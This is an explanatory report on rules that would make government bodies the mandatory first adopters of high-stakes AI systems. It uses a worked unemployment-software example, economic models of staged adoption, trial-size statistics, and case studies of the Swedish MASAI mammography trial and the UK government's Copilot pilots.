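# Governments as mandatory first adopters of high-stakes AI systems

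## What a government-first rule would require

A government-first rule would require a public institution, the first adopter, to use a high-stakes AI system under observation before anyone else, and would delay wider sale until the results are in. A high-stakes AI system is one whose errors can cost people their money, liberty, health or safety, or can endanger the public. Drugs and weapons already go through something similar. Patients in a trial take a new drug before pharmacies may stock it, and armies run operational tests, in which ordinary soldiers try a weapon in realistic conditions, before buying it in quantity. AI systems mostly do not go through this stage. Retail Banker International reported that no law in Britain requires anyone to assess an AI system before firms in regulated sectors use it, although banks do carry out their own reviews.

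Suppose a company sells software that decides unemployment claims. It reads the application, the former employer's account and the wage records, then grants or refuses the benefit. A wrong refusal can leave an eligible person unable to pay rent. The company hopes to sell the software to labour offices across the country and later to private insurers, which decide similar claims on income-protection policies. Under a government-first rule, one labour office would have to use the software on real claims, and someone would have to measure the harm it caused, before insurers could use it.

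### The four parts

Real use inside a public institution means that the software's output affects decisions. If the labour office runs the software in the background while case officers decide every claim as before, the office learns how often the software disagrees with its staff, and no claimant loses anything. This test is useful, but it cannot show what happens once busy officers start accepting whatever the software recommends, or once claimants learn which phrases get an application approved. Real use on a limited scale is a pilot, with or without a comparison group.

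A government-first rule would require a government institution to adopt the system and bar the vendor from selling it elsewhere in the meantime. A law that only requires agencies to test systems before deploying them is a safety rule for agencies, not a government-first rule, because a private insurer could still buy the same software without waiting.

To measure harm, the office has to write down beforehand what would count as harm, such as wrongful refusals, late payments and false accusations of fraud, and then look for it. The number of successful appeals is a poor guide, since some people who lose a benefit never appeal. It would be better to have experienced officers reassess a random sample of refused claims and to compare the results with claims that staff handled without the software. The office also has to look beyond technical accuracy. The Policing Project's *Six Steps Policymakers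 Can Take Now for Safer and More Effective AI*, which the New York University centre published in October 2024, gives the example of a gunshot detector. A city needs to know whether the device detects gunfire accurately, and also whether using it leads to more arrests for gun crime or to less gun crime.

The trial's result must then determine whether the system gets wider approval, meaning formal or practical permission to sell or release it beyond the trial. Someone needs the power to refuse that approval, and should decide before the trial starts how much harm is too much, because afterwards there will be a contract and a public announcement to defend. A waiver, an official decision to skip a required test or safeguard, can make this requirement ineffective even while the rule remains in force.

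### Laboratory tests, early purchases and sandboxes

A government institute can examine a system without putting it to use. The UK's AI Security Institute does this with models that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers submit voluntarily. For the unemployment software, evaluators might feed it several thousand old claims with known outcomes and try to trick it with forged documents. They would learn a good deal at little expense and without putting anyone's benefits at risk, but they would not learn what the office does with the software's answers. *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight*, from the New York research institute Data & Society, raises a version of this objection to the American government's 2026 plans for testing models before release. It calls for checks along the whole chain of development and deployment instead of the plan's single checkpoint in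 a laboratory.

Under ordinary procurement, a public body may be among the first to buy a new system, but no rule requires it to be. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) mentions ChatGPT Gov, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that the company announced in January 2025 for American agencies to run in their own cloud systems. Agencies were free to decline it, and OpenAI's other sales did not depend on how it went.

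A regulatory sandbox is harder to tell apart from a government-first rule, because it does put supervision before sale. A firm tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision and gets some relief from the usual rules or penalties. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, traces the idea to British regulation of financial technology in 2016. The EU AI Act sets out the European version for AI in its article on *AI regulatory sandboxes*. The firm and the authority agree on a plan, which may include tests in real conditions. The authority can suspend the tests if a serious risk can't be controlled, and it writes an exit report at the end. A firm that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to third parties.

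The bodies that later check whether the product meets the law must also take the exit report "positively into account", to speed up their procedures. But entry is voluntary, so a firm that expects an embarrassing report can stay out and seek approval by the normal route. Marcelin also warns that firms may pick the country with the least stringent sandbox. No public institution has to use the product either, so the unemployment software could go through its sandbox at a private insurer.

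| Arrangement | Real use inside a public institution | Obligation to go first | Measurement of harm | Wider approval depends on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-first rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory evaluation by a government institute | No | No | Partly: failures in tests, not harm to people | Usually not |
| Ordinary early purchase | Yes | No | Only if the buyer chooses | No |
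| Regulatory sandbox | Possible, but not necessary | No | Yes, under an agreed plan | Partly: a good report helps, but firms can skip the sandbox |

### The case for going first

The simplest argument for having governments go first is their size, which makes rare errors more likely to appear. If the software wrongly refuses one eligible person in 500 because it misreads some uncommon pattern of work, a trial on 100 eligible claimants has about an 80% chance of including no such case. An office with 50,000 eligible claimants would have about a hundred on average. The office also holds wage records and past decisions to check the software against, and it can see whether the same person comes back three months later in worse trouble. An insurer sees only its own customers and has commercial reasons to keep its mistakes quiet.

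Public bodies also have duties that produce evidence almost as a by-product. A labour office generally has to give reasons for a refusal and hear appeals, and auditors and legislators can question it. It can also stop using the software if it has kept enough case officers to go back to deciding claims by hand, but saving on case officers is usually the reason for buying the software.

More evidence is badly needed on whether AI tools work. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found "a surprising lack of evidence" on this, even in purely technical terms, and a need to evaluate the tools where people use them. In 2023 the Royal Statistical Society urged the British government to invest in AI evaluation on the scale of the country's Covid treatment trials. Those trials ruled out hydroxychloroquine, showed that the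 cheap steroid dexamethasone worked, and possibly saved a million lives, by the society's estimate. The society argued that AI without proper evaluation is in the same position as medicine before the thalidomide disaster, when people accepted claims about a drug on authority.

The Covid comparison is a good argument for large public trials but a weaker one for requiring governments to go first. The British trials were worth running even though doctors in many countries were already giving patients hydroxychloroquine.

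### The case against

When a labour office tests an AI system on unemployed people, they have no other labour office to go to. This is a captive trial, meaning one on people who cannot easily avoid the institution running it, such as soldiers, benefit claimants, patients or the institution's own staff. By contrast, for real-world tests outside a regulatory sandbox, the EU AI Act's article on *Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* requires participants to consent freely beforehand, and the preceding article lets them withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged.

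In a labour office, claimants' consent to using the software is hardly free if the alternative is a six-week queue for a human officer. But if opting out is easy, the claimants who stay will differ from those who leave, perhaps in the ways that make the software fail, and the harm measured won't be representative of all claimants. A rule-maker therefore has to give up some fairness to claimants or some accuracy in measuring harm. Government offices also lack a warning that private sellers get when dissatisfied customers leave, because claimants can't go elsewhere. The Policing Project wants pilots but cautions that their designers must not load the burden onto particular communities.

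A successful government trial may not show that an AI system will work elsewhere. Huang (2022), in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, cites research on AI devices that detect a collapsed lung. The American drug regulator had approved the devices, and they were highly accurate at one clinical site but performed worse at a second, where the patients were different. If accuracy can drop between two hospitals doing the same job, a year of good results in a labour office is weak evidence of how a system will perform at an insurer with different customers and different reasons to refuse them. The finding is also a reason to distrust laboratory results and try systems in real places, but it suggests trying them in several, and a government-first rule as usually imagined starts with one. The problem is greater for general-purpose models. The language model inside the unemployment software may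 also write computer code for a bank, and using it on benefit claims will not test how well it does that.

The state may also want the product to succeed, perhaps because a minister has promised savings or the government is courting the industry. Vaintrob recommends exploring ways to separate the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it, and warns that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to evade oversight.

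Her evidence points to another difficulty, which she does not draw out because she is not proposing a government-first rule. In early 2025, private-sector job advertisements in the United States were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. Civilian agencies were slow to adopt AI. A rule requiring them to go first would either make everyone else wait for the slowest buyers or make those agencies hurry.

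### Who has proposed which part

Huang's proposal, a memo for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is mainly about measurement. She wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to run a laboratory testbed for AI systems that the government buys to serve the public. Agencies would describe each system's purpose, its designers, its training data and the people it affects. A mixed team of researchers would choose the tests case by case, because a benefits system and a park guide fail in different ways. The team would then issue a "report card" with the results, the ways the system could malfunction and advice on monitoring it in use. A bad report card would embarrass the vendor of the unemployment software, but nothing in the plan would stop the government from buying it.

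The Policing Project's proposal comes closer to real use. The group observes that public agencies' AI systems remain largely untested in real-world conditions, and it asks policymakers to require agencies to run pilots or limited deployments, with monitoring and safeguards, before large-scale use. Because a single police force has little leverage over a vendor, it also recommends statewide purchasing standards to pool agencies' bargaining power.

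The most detailed text is an American bill, the US Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act*, which Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced in June 2024. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Tillis Introduce Bipartisan Bill* presents it as a set of guardrails for federal purchasing. The substitute text that Peters drafted for the committee would have barred federal agencies from using AI for a high-risk purpose before testing it "in an operational, real-world setting" to find out how likely and how severe adverse outcomes were. The definition of an adverse outcome includes the wrongful denial of a benefit to someone eligible, the harm in the unemployment example. If new information changed the risks, the agency would have had to decide whether to pause, stop or continue using the AI.

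The bill was less strict about the decision to use a system. An agency had to determine whether the benefits outweighed the risks. If they did not, and the agency could not reduce the risks, it "may decide to reevaluate" the use, but the section did not ban going ahead outright. Agency heads could also waive the testing requirement in writing, on the ground that it would raise overall risk, unacceptably impede critical operations or conflict with national security. A waiver lasted a year, after which the agency had to comply or stop using the system. A separate, optional programme let agencies buy technology in stages, with up to a year to prove an idea and up to another year to try it on a small scale before full use.

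None of this applied to private sales. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Report 118-291* (2024), which records a vote of 8 to 3 in favour, agrees with the Congressional Budget Office that the bill contained no private-sector mandates. The bill usually would not even have covered the unemployment software, because US states, not federal agencies, decide unemployment claims.

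Vaintrob, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that an agency that adopts AI gradually has time to train staff and test repeatedly. One that waits may have to adopt it in a rush during a crisis, when it will drop any safeguard that is hard to follow. She therefore wants faster adoption and more capacity for testing AI in high-stakes areas, and would make such testing mandatory only once that capacity exists. That order seems sensible, because requiring tests from an office with nobody able to do them will mostly lead to waivers.

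No government appears to have all four parts in force. The PREPARED for AI Act never became law. Under the American scheme, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners, the organisations picked to receive it ahead of the public. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, though Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, thinks the scheme amounts to licensing. Britain also relies on voluntary submissions. The European Union has written the most into law, but its sandboxes would not oblige governments to adopt systems first. As of August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running, with 12 high-risk systems in it, and the deadline for the other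 member states has since slipped from August 2026 to August 2027.

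## What economic and statistical theory says about trying AI on a few people first

Trying an AI system on a few people first delays its benefits for most people, but may reveal its harms while few people face them. Economists who have modelled this trade-off disagree about how much delay is worthwhile, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harms and whether anyone can undo a release.

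### A two-period example

Suppose a labour ministry can launch the unemployment software everywhere at once, or try it on 5% of claimants first. In each of two equal periods, the software brings every claimant it serves a benefit b = 1, say from faster decisions. With probability p = 0.04 it has a hidden flaw, in which case it also does an average harm of h = 20 per period to each claimant it serves. The ministry can end a small trial but can't reverse a general launch, because by then it will have let its case officers go.

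Launching to everyone brings an expected b − ph = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 per person in each period, or 0.4 over both.

If the ministry starts with a trial on a share s = 0.05, the first period brings only s(b − ph) = 0.01. Let d be the chance that the trial detects the flaw if there is one. When it does, the ministry drops the software. Otherwise it launches to everyone for the second period, and the flaw slips through with probability p(1 − d). The trial is therefore worth

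s(b − ph) + (1 − pd)b − p(1 − d)h.

At d = 0.8 this comes to 0.01 + 0.968 − 0.16 = 0.818, about twice the value of launching at once. At d = 0.2 it is 0.01 + 0.992 − 0.64 = 0.362, which is worse than launching at once. With these numbers the formula reduces to 0.21 + 0.76d, which equals 0.4, the value of launching at once, when d = 0.25. The trial is therefore better than launching at once if it has more than a 25% chance of catching the flaw.

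In general, the break-even value of d is (1 − s)(b − ph) / [p(h − b)]. The numerator is the benefit that 95% of claimants lose by waiting, and the denominator is the expected loss that a perfect trial would prevent. The break-even value depends heavily on the size of the harm, h. With h = 24 it falls to about 4%, so nearly any trial is worth holding. With h = 10 it rises above 100%, so even a perfect trial isn't worth the wait. This is a reason to limit a government-first rule to systems that really are high-stakes. The calculation also counts a 4% chance of disaster only by its average harm, and a ministry that fears disasters more than that should accept a weaker trial.

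Now suppose the ministry keeps its case officers and can withdraw the software after one period. A general launch then works as a very large trial. If the launch reveals the flaw with probability D, it is worth 0.4 + 0.76D, and starting small is better only when d exceeds D by more than 0.25.

| Expected value per person | Detection chance 0.2 | Detection chance 0.25 | Detection chance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
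| Trial on 5% first | 0.362 | 0.400 | 0.818 |
| Launch to all, irreversible | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Launch to all, reversible, with the same detection chance as the trial | 0.552 | 0.590 | 1.008 |

However, a general launch may detect less than a trial, because it leaves no claimants outside the system for comparison and perhaps nobody has the job of looking. If D were 0.3, a reversible launch would be worth 0.628, and a trial with d = 0.8 would be worth clearly more.

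### Does harm appear with time or with use?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for adopting new technologies gradually. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors already using it will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether this will happen, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The best policy in this model is to let sectors adopt gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely.

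The paper's numerical illustration assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Under the paper's formula for updating beliefs, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

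In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, a better technology should spread faster.

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax would slow all firms without changing the order. They suggest letting sectors with low potential damage adopt freely while the others wait until a set date. They call this a "regulatory sandbox", though it differs from the European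 scheme of that name. Their proposal is close to the opposite of a government-first rule for high-stakes systems, which would begin in places such as benefit offices and hospitals.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology, which they acknowledge is the weak point. Under that assumption a trial would have no purpose, because people would learn just as much if nobody used the technology. They defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That may be reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks, but it fits the unemployment software poorly, since nobody will discover just by waiting that the software mishandles seasonal workers.

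Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting harm equals the share of the population that adopts AI, so adoption is valuable partly for the evidence it produces. If society can reverse adoption, the best first step is to adopt fully or not at all. Full adoption can be right even when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, because society can withdraw the system if it proves harmful. For example, with a benefit of b = 1, a harm of h = 20 and no discounting, expected harm exceeds the benefit once the probability of harm, p, passes 5%, but full adoption remains worthwhile until p reaches about 9.5%.

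If adoption is irreversible, how much AI a planner should adopt at first depends on its initial beliefs. A planner who expects AI to do more good than harm should adopt less than it would if there were nothing to learn, so that fewer people are stuck with AI if it turns out to be harmful. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise refuse AI, may have reason to adopt a little to learn about its effects.

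Under Gans's assumption, a small trial can be worth less than launching at once. In the ministry's example, a 5% trial would have d = 0.05 and be worth 0.248, compared with 0.4 for an immediate launch. The trial would have to cover about 21% of claimants to be worth more than that. If even the trial users could not go back, as in Gans's irreversible case, the best share for the first period would be about 63%, which is larger than what most people would call a pilot. This is somewhat at odds with *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a commentary in which he recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited.

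The chance of detecting a fault depends mainly on the number of people in a trial, not their share of the population. A 5% trial covers 100,000 people if there are two million claimants, enough to expose any common fault, but only 100 if there are 2,000. The first users also tend to reveal more than later ones, who mostly run into the same problems.

### What developers would do on their own

So far a public-spirited planner has made every decision. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) adds a developer who chooses how novel a system to build. Greater novelty makes the system more useful and its side effects more uncertain. The developer suffers from those side effects only as one household among many. The developer can first release the system to a tiny test group, which reveals the harm exactly, and then decide whether to release it generally.

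In this model, the developer builds something too risky even with compulsory testing and official approval. Approval keeps the worst systems off the market, but the developer doesn't count most of the harm done by the systems that pass, so it overvalues novelty.

Making the developer pay for all the harm solves this problem, because the developer then faces the same costs and benefits as society. This fails when the law limits the developer's liability to its revenue, because the developer then expects to pay less than the full harm and is too ready to skip the test. Guerreiro and colleagues find that combining compulsory testing with limited liability works whenever testing is worthwhile. Once the test has revealed the harm, the limit no longer matters, because a developer that would lose all its revenue to compensation has no reason to release the system.

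Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), a later version of the paper, reaches a different conclusion. It assumes that the developer has already built the system, is more optimistic about it than the regulator, and keeps its beliefs private. Even unlimited liability no longer works, because an optimistic developer expects to owe little. A tax on expected harm would have to vary with the developer's beliefs, and a developer that had to report them would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The regulator can reach the best outcome, without knowing the developer's beliefs, if it limits the number of first-period users and then uses the test results to approve or withdraw the system.

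These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2023 model is partly about what developers choose to build, while the 2026 model takes the system as given. A company that sells software to labour offices chooses what to build, so liability seems useful even where a trial is compulsory. A government-first rule that protected vendors from claims in return for taking part would weaken the incentive that liability gives them. The European sandboxes preserve this incentive by keeping firms liable.

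The 2026 model also gives a reason to set a maximum size for the trial. A developer left to itself would test on too many people, because it ignores most of the harm the test does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as evidence that developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. The example supports their claim that companies will run such tests, but it doesn't show that companies would choose the right size of test or withdraw a profitable product after a bad result.

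The 2026 model replaces Gans's proportional rule with a curve on which the first users reveal more than later ones. Suppose a flaw is certain to be detected only if the whole population uses the system. A trial on 5% of the population might then have a 22% or a 47% chance of detecting it, depending on how steeply the curve rises at the start. The ministry's break-even point of 25% lies between the two. Guerreiro and colleagues don't estimate the steepness, so the ministry can't tell from their theory whether its trial is worth holding.

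Both versions depend on being able to withdraw the system after its first release. The 2026 paper represents the irreversible case by giving the second period no weight, which means the regulator should approve or forbid the system at the start. This is a strange choice, because it removes the later decision that a trial would inform. In the ministry's example, a trial is most useful when a general launch is irreversible, as long as the ministry can still end the trial.

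Households in the main model can also protect themselves from harm to users by not buying the system. Claimants in a captive trial can't, so their situation is closer to the extension in which behavioural biases lead people to overlook such harm when they buy. Guerreiro and colleagues find a larger gap between what developers do and what is best for society in that extension.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer who learns privately about a technology's harms and benefits while developing it. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how fast. The policy that does best if this learning goes in the worst possible way for the public combines a fixed entry fee, free experimentation up to a certain level, and a hard cap beyond that.

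The regulator sets the fee at the most a developer would pay if it expected to learn nothing along the way. Below the cap, further development costs the developer nothing extra. The developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, so if the developer stops because of bad news, the regulator would want to stop too. A charge on every further step could make the developer stop when continuing would still benefit the public.

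The cap guards against optimism that grows only because nothing has gone wrong yet. Each step without a disaster can make a developer just hopeful enough to take another, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under many other policies, including a constant tax on each unit of development, this process can cause unlimited losses to the public. But the cap sometimes also stops a technology when both the developer and the public would gain from continuing.

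In the basic model, the regulator never learns. When Koh and Sanguanmoo allow it to learn, the best cap changes with the regulator's own beliefs, regardless of how confident the developer is. This is a decent argument for a government trial, which would give the regulator its own evidence. It also suggests that a vendor's assurances should not be enough to extend the trial to more offices.

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their policy to regulatory sandboxes, but entry to a European sandbox is voluntary, while a developer that refuses to enter theirs cannot develop the technology. They also assume that development is irreversible, reasoning that people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. This assumption fits research on powerful AI models better than it fits office software, which an agency can at least switch off.

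### How many cases a trial needs

In a real trial, the chance of detecting a fault depends on how often the fault appears, how many cases the trial covers and whether anyone notices it.

If the unemployment software fails in a fraction q of cases, independently of one another, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons. After n operations without a given complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can rule out a rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 cases without a failure.

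Medical researchers use the rule of three when they plan studies. For *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, they expected to be able to recruit 1,250 patients within two years, and calculated that if none had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added comparison groups of patients who did not receive it. A labour office is in much the same position, because its case officers also refuse eligible people by mistake. It needs to know whether the software does so more often, and the rule of three can't show that because it applies only when there have been no failures.

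A clean record also means little if nobody looked hard for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of medical studies to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. If the labour office's checks catch only one wrongful refusal in four, it needs 120,000 apparently clean cases instead of 30,000.

The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in decision calculations. A ministry that assumed a 3% failure rate after 100 cases without a failure might reject good software merely because the trial was small. They recommend starting from what people already know, which for the ministry would include the record of similar software elsewhere, and then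 working with the whole range of plausible rates.

A bigger difficulty for a government-first rule is that the cases are not independent. Claims from one office resemble each other because they involve the same local employers and officers, and the officers may all be in the habit of accepting the software's advice. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases from each office and r is the correlation between two cases from the same office. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

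A trial of 30,000 claims, 500 from each of 60 offices, is worth only about 5,000 independent cases if outcomes within an office have a correlation of just 0.01, because the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99. If no claim fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6 in 10,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent claims would give. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure drops from 95% to 39%.

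If all 30,000 claims come from a single office, the same formula leaves about 100 effective cases. Processing more claims there would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 100. This is only a rough guide, since statisticians devised the design effect for averages, and rare failures may cluster much more or much less than the 0.01 assumed here. But it is a strong reason to spread a trial over many offices, and it qualifies the argument that a government's size makes rare errors visible. If a local pattern of work triggers an error, even a large office may see several hundred cases of it or none.

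A 39% chance of detection would still pass the ministry's 25% test, while one office's 100 effective cases would give only a 1% chance. But the harm of 20 was an average over everyone the software serves. For a failure in 1 of 10,000 cases to produce that average, each failure would have to do harm equal to 200,000 times the ordinary benefit to one claimant. A wrongful refusal isn't that harmful, but a leak of every claimant's records might be, because it would hurt everyone at once. If the harm comes from mistakes that affect one person at a time, an average of 20 means that the mistakes are either frequent or extremely serious. A trial worth 5,000 independent cases would almost certainly include a failure that occurs once in 500 cases, so modest trials are much better at finding common mistakes than rare disasters.

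### From the trial to the market

Guerreiro and colleagues model all households as identical, so a finding about the test group holds for everyone else and it makes no difference which households go first. None of the economic models requires the first users to be in a public institution. In reality, the choice of first adopter affects how much a trial reveals about the market.

Later buyers may serve different people from those in the government's trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. Suppose that self-employed people make up 1% of the labour office's claimants and 20% of a private insurer's customers. A trial with no failures in 5,000 effective cases puts the overall failure rate below 0.06%. But only 50 of those cases involve self-employed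 people, so their failure rate could be as high as 6%. Failures among them would then affect 1.2% of all the insurer's cases, twenty times the limit that the trial seemed to establish. The remedy is to recruit more of the people whom later buyers will serve, but a labour office can recruit only from its own claimants.

Behaviour can also change with scale, even when the users are the same kind of people. Gans argues that laboratory results carry over when the processes under study are stable, as they often are for drugs and building materials, but less well when AI interacts with human behaviour. Laboratory tests of a new social media algorithm may show no harm in the short run but miss how it changes behaviour once it is in general use. Small trials share some of this weakness. If 5% of claimants use the software, advice on how to word an application has little value. Once everyone uses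 it, websites will offer such advice, and the software will process different applications from those in the trial.

Deliberate attacks are harder to allow for, because the rule of three treats failures as random events with a steady rate, while fraudsters choose when and where to strike. They have little to gain from studying software used by one labour office, but much more once fifty insurers use it. An attacker who finds a weakness during the trial may wait until the general launch to exploit it. Thirty thousand claims handled without a failure are therefore almost no evidence about organised fraud. The usual substitute is red-teaming, in which experts try to break the system. Guerreiro and colleagues mention it alongside limited releases but leave it out of their model. A government-first rule would need red-teaming as well as real use, though much of it could be done in a laboratory.

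The vendor may also replace the software before the trial ends. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, points out that AI capabilities now advance over months, whereas earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use. If a trial lasts a year and the vendor changes the underlying model every four months, 30,000 cases become 10,000 for each version, and the upper limit on any one version's failure rate triples. The older cases are still some evidence if the update was small, but a new model may fail on different claims. A shorter trial avoids the problem but misses slow harms, and the window of up to 30 days in the White House order is shorter than most benefit disputes. The ministry could insist on a single version for the whole year, but it might then be approving a product that the vendor no longer sells. If it allows updates,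 it has to decide before the trial starts which changes are large enough to restart the count of clean cases.

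## Controlled trials inside health services and government offices

A few public services have compared AI with their usual practice under a plan set in advance. In the best of these trials, Swedish researchers took almost five years to answer a hard safety question about AI in breast screening.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software called Transpara scored the mammograms of half the women from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for tumours. The danger was that more cancers would be missed because mammograms with lower scores no longer had a second reading.

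*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. An interim check of the first 80,033 women, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers took it only as evidence that detection had not declined. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. According to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support.

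Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has become safer, because the software might find more tumours that grow too slowly to ever cause harm while missing dangerous ones. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or about 82 cancers and 93. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI "non-inferior" if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI narrowly met that standard. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since a gap of this size could easily be chance, although the cancer news site ecancer reported that AI reduces later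 diagnoses by 12%.

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. But this percentage is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening, so extra detections raise it even if those cancers are harmless. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, or might never have caused illness. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but results from later screening rounds would be better evidence.

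Several features of the trial made it possible to answer the safety question. Women were randomly assigned to the two groups, which therefore differed only by chance, apart from how radiologists read their mammograms. The researchers had named interval cancers as the main outcome in the protocol and entered the trial in a public register, so they could not switch unnoticed to a more favourable measure. They then waited for the missed cancers to appear. Sweden's national cancer register makes it easier to trace tumours diagnosed outside the screening programme. The expert panel also cites studies without random assignment, which found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI. MASAI also found more cancers with AI, so its main contribution was the evidence on what screening had missed.

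Even a trial of this size provides little evidence about rare failures. Suppose some harm normally affects one woman in 10,000, or about five women in each group. If AI doubled the rate, there would be about eleven cases in the AI group, and the researchers usually couldn't distinguish the increase from chance. MASAI could measure interval cancers because they are more than ten times as common as this hypothetical harm and the researchers had already planned to count them.

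The result also applies only to version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past mammograms, compared it with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, more of these cancers would therefore get a second reader, which is probably an improvement. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. A health service that buys version 2.1 has good reason to expect results at least as good as MASAI's, but the trial did not test that version.

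MASAI used AI in a public service and measured harm carefully, but no wider approval depended on it. Transpara already had clearance in the United States and Europe. ScienceBlog reports that several Swedish and Danish screening programmes have adopted AI, mainly because they are short of staff, and that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. A rule that made everyone wait for the interval-cancer results would have delayed the software, and its 44% saving in reading time, until January 2026.

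### Microsoft Copilot in British government offices

The British government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs, were larger than most office pilots but showed much less. Copilot was already on general sale, and drafting emails is not a high-stakes use. The trials are still useful here because three government bodies studied the same product at about the same time and reached different conclusions depending on what they measured.

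The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 staff in twelve organisations from October to December 2024. Its best-known finding is that users saved 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial that asked users to choose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. The trial had no comparison group, and nobody timed any work.

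Only 7,115 people replied, and they were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Of these, 2% had never used it, while Microsoft's usage data showed that around a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If the people who did not reply had saved no time, the average saving would drop to about 9 minutes. That estimate is too low, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

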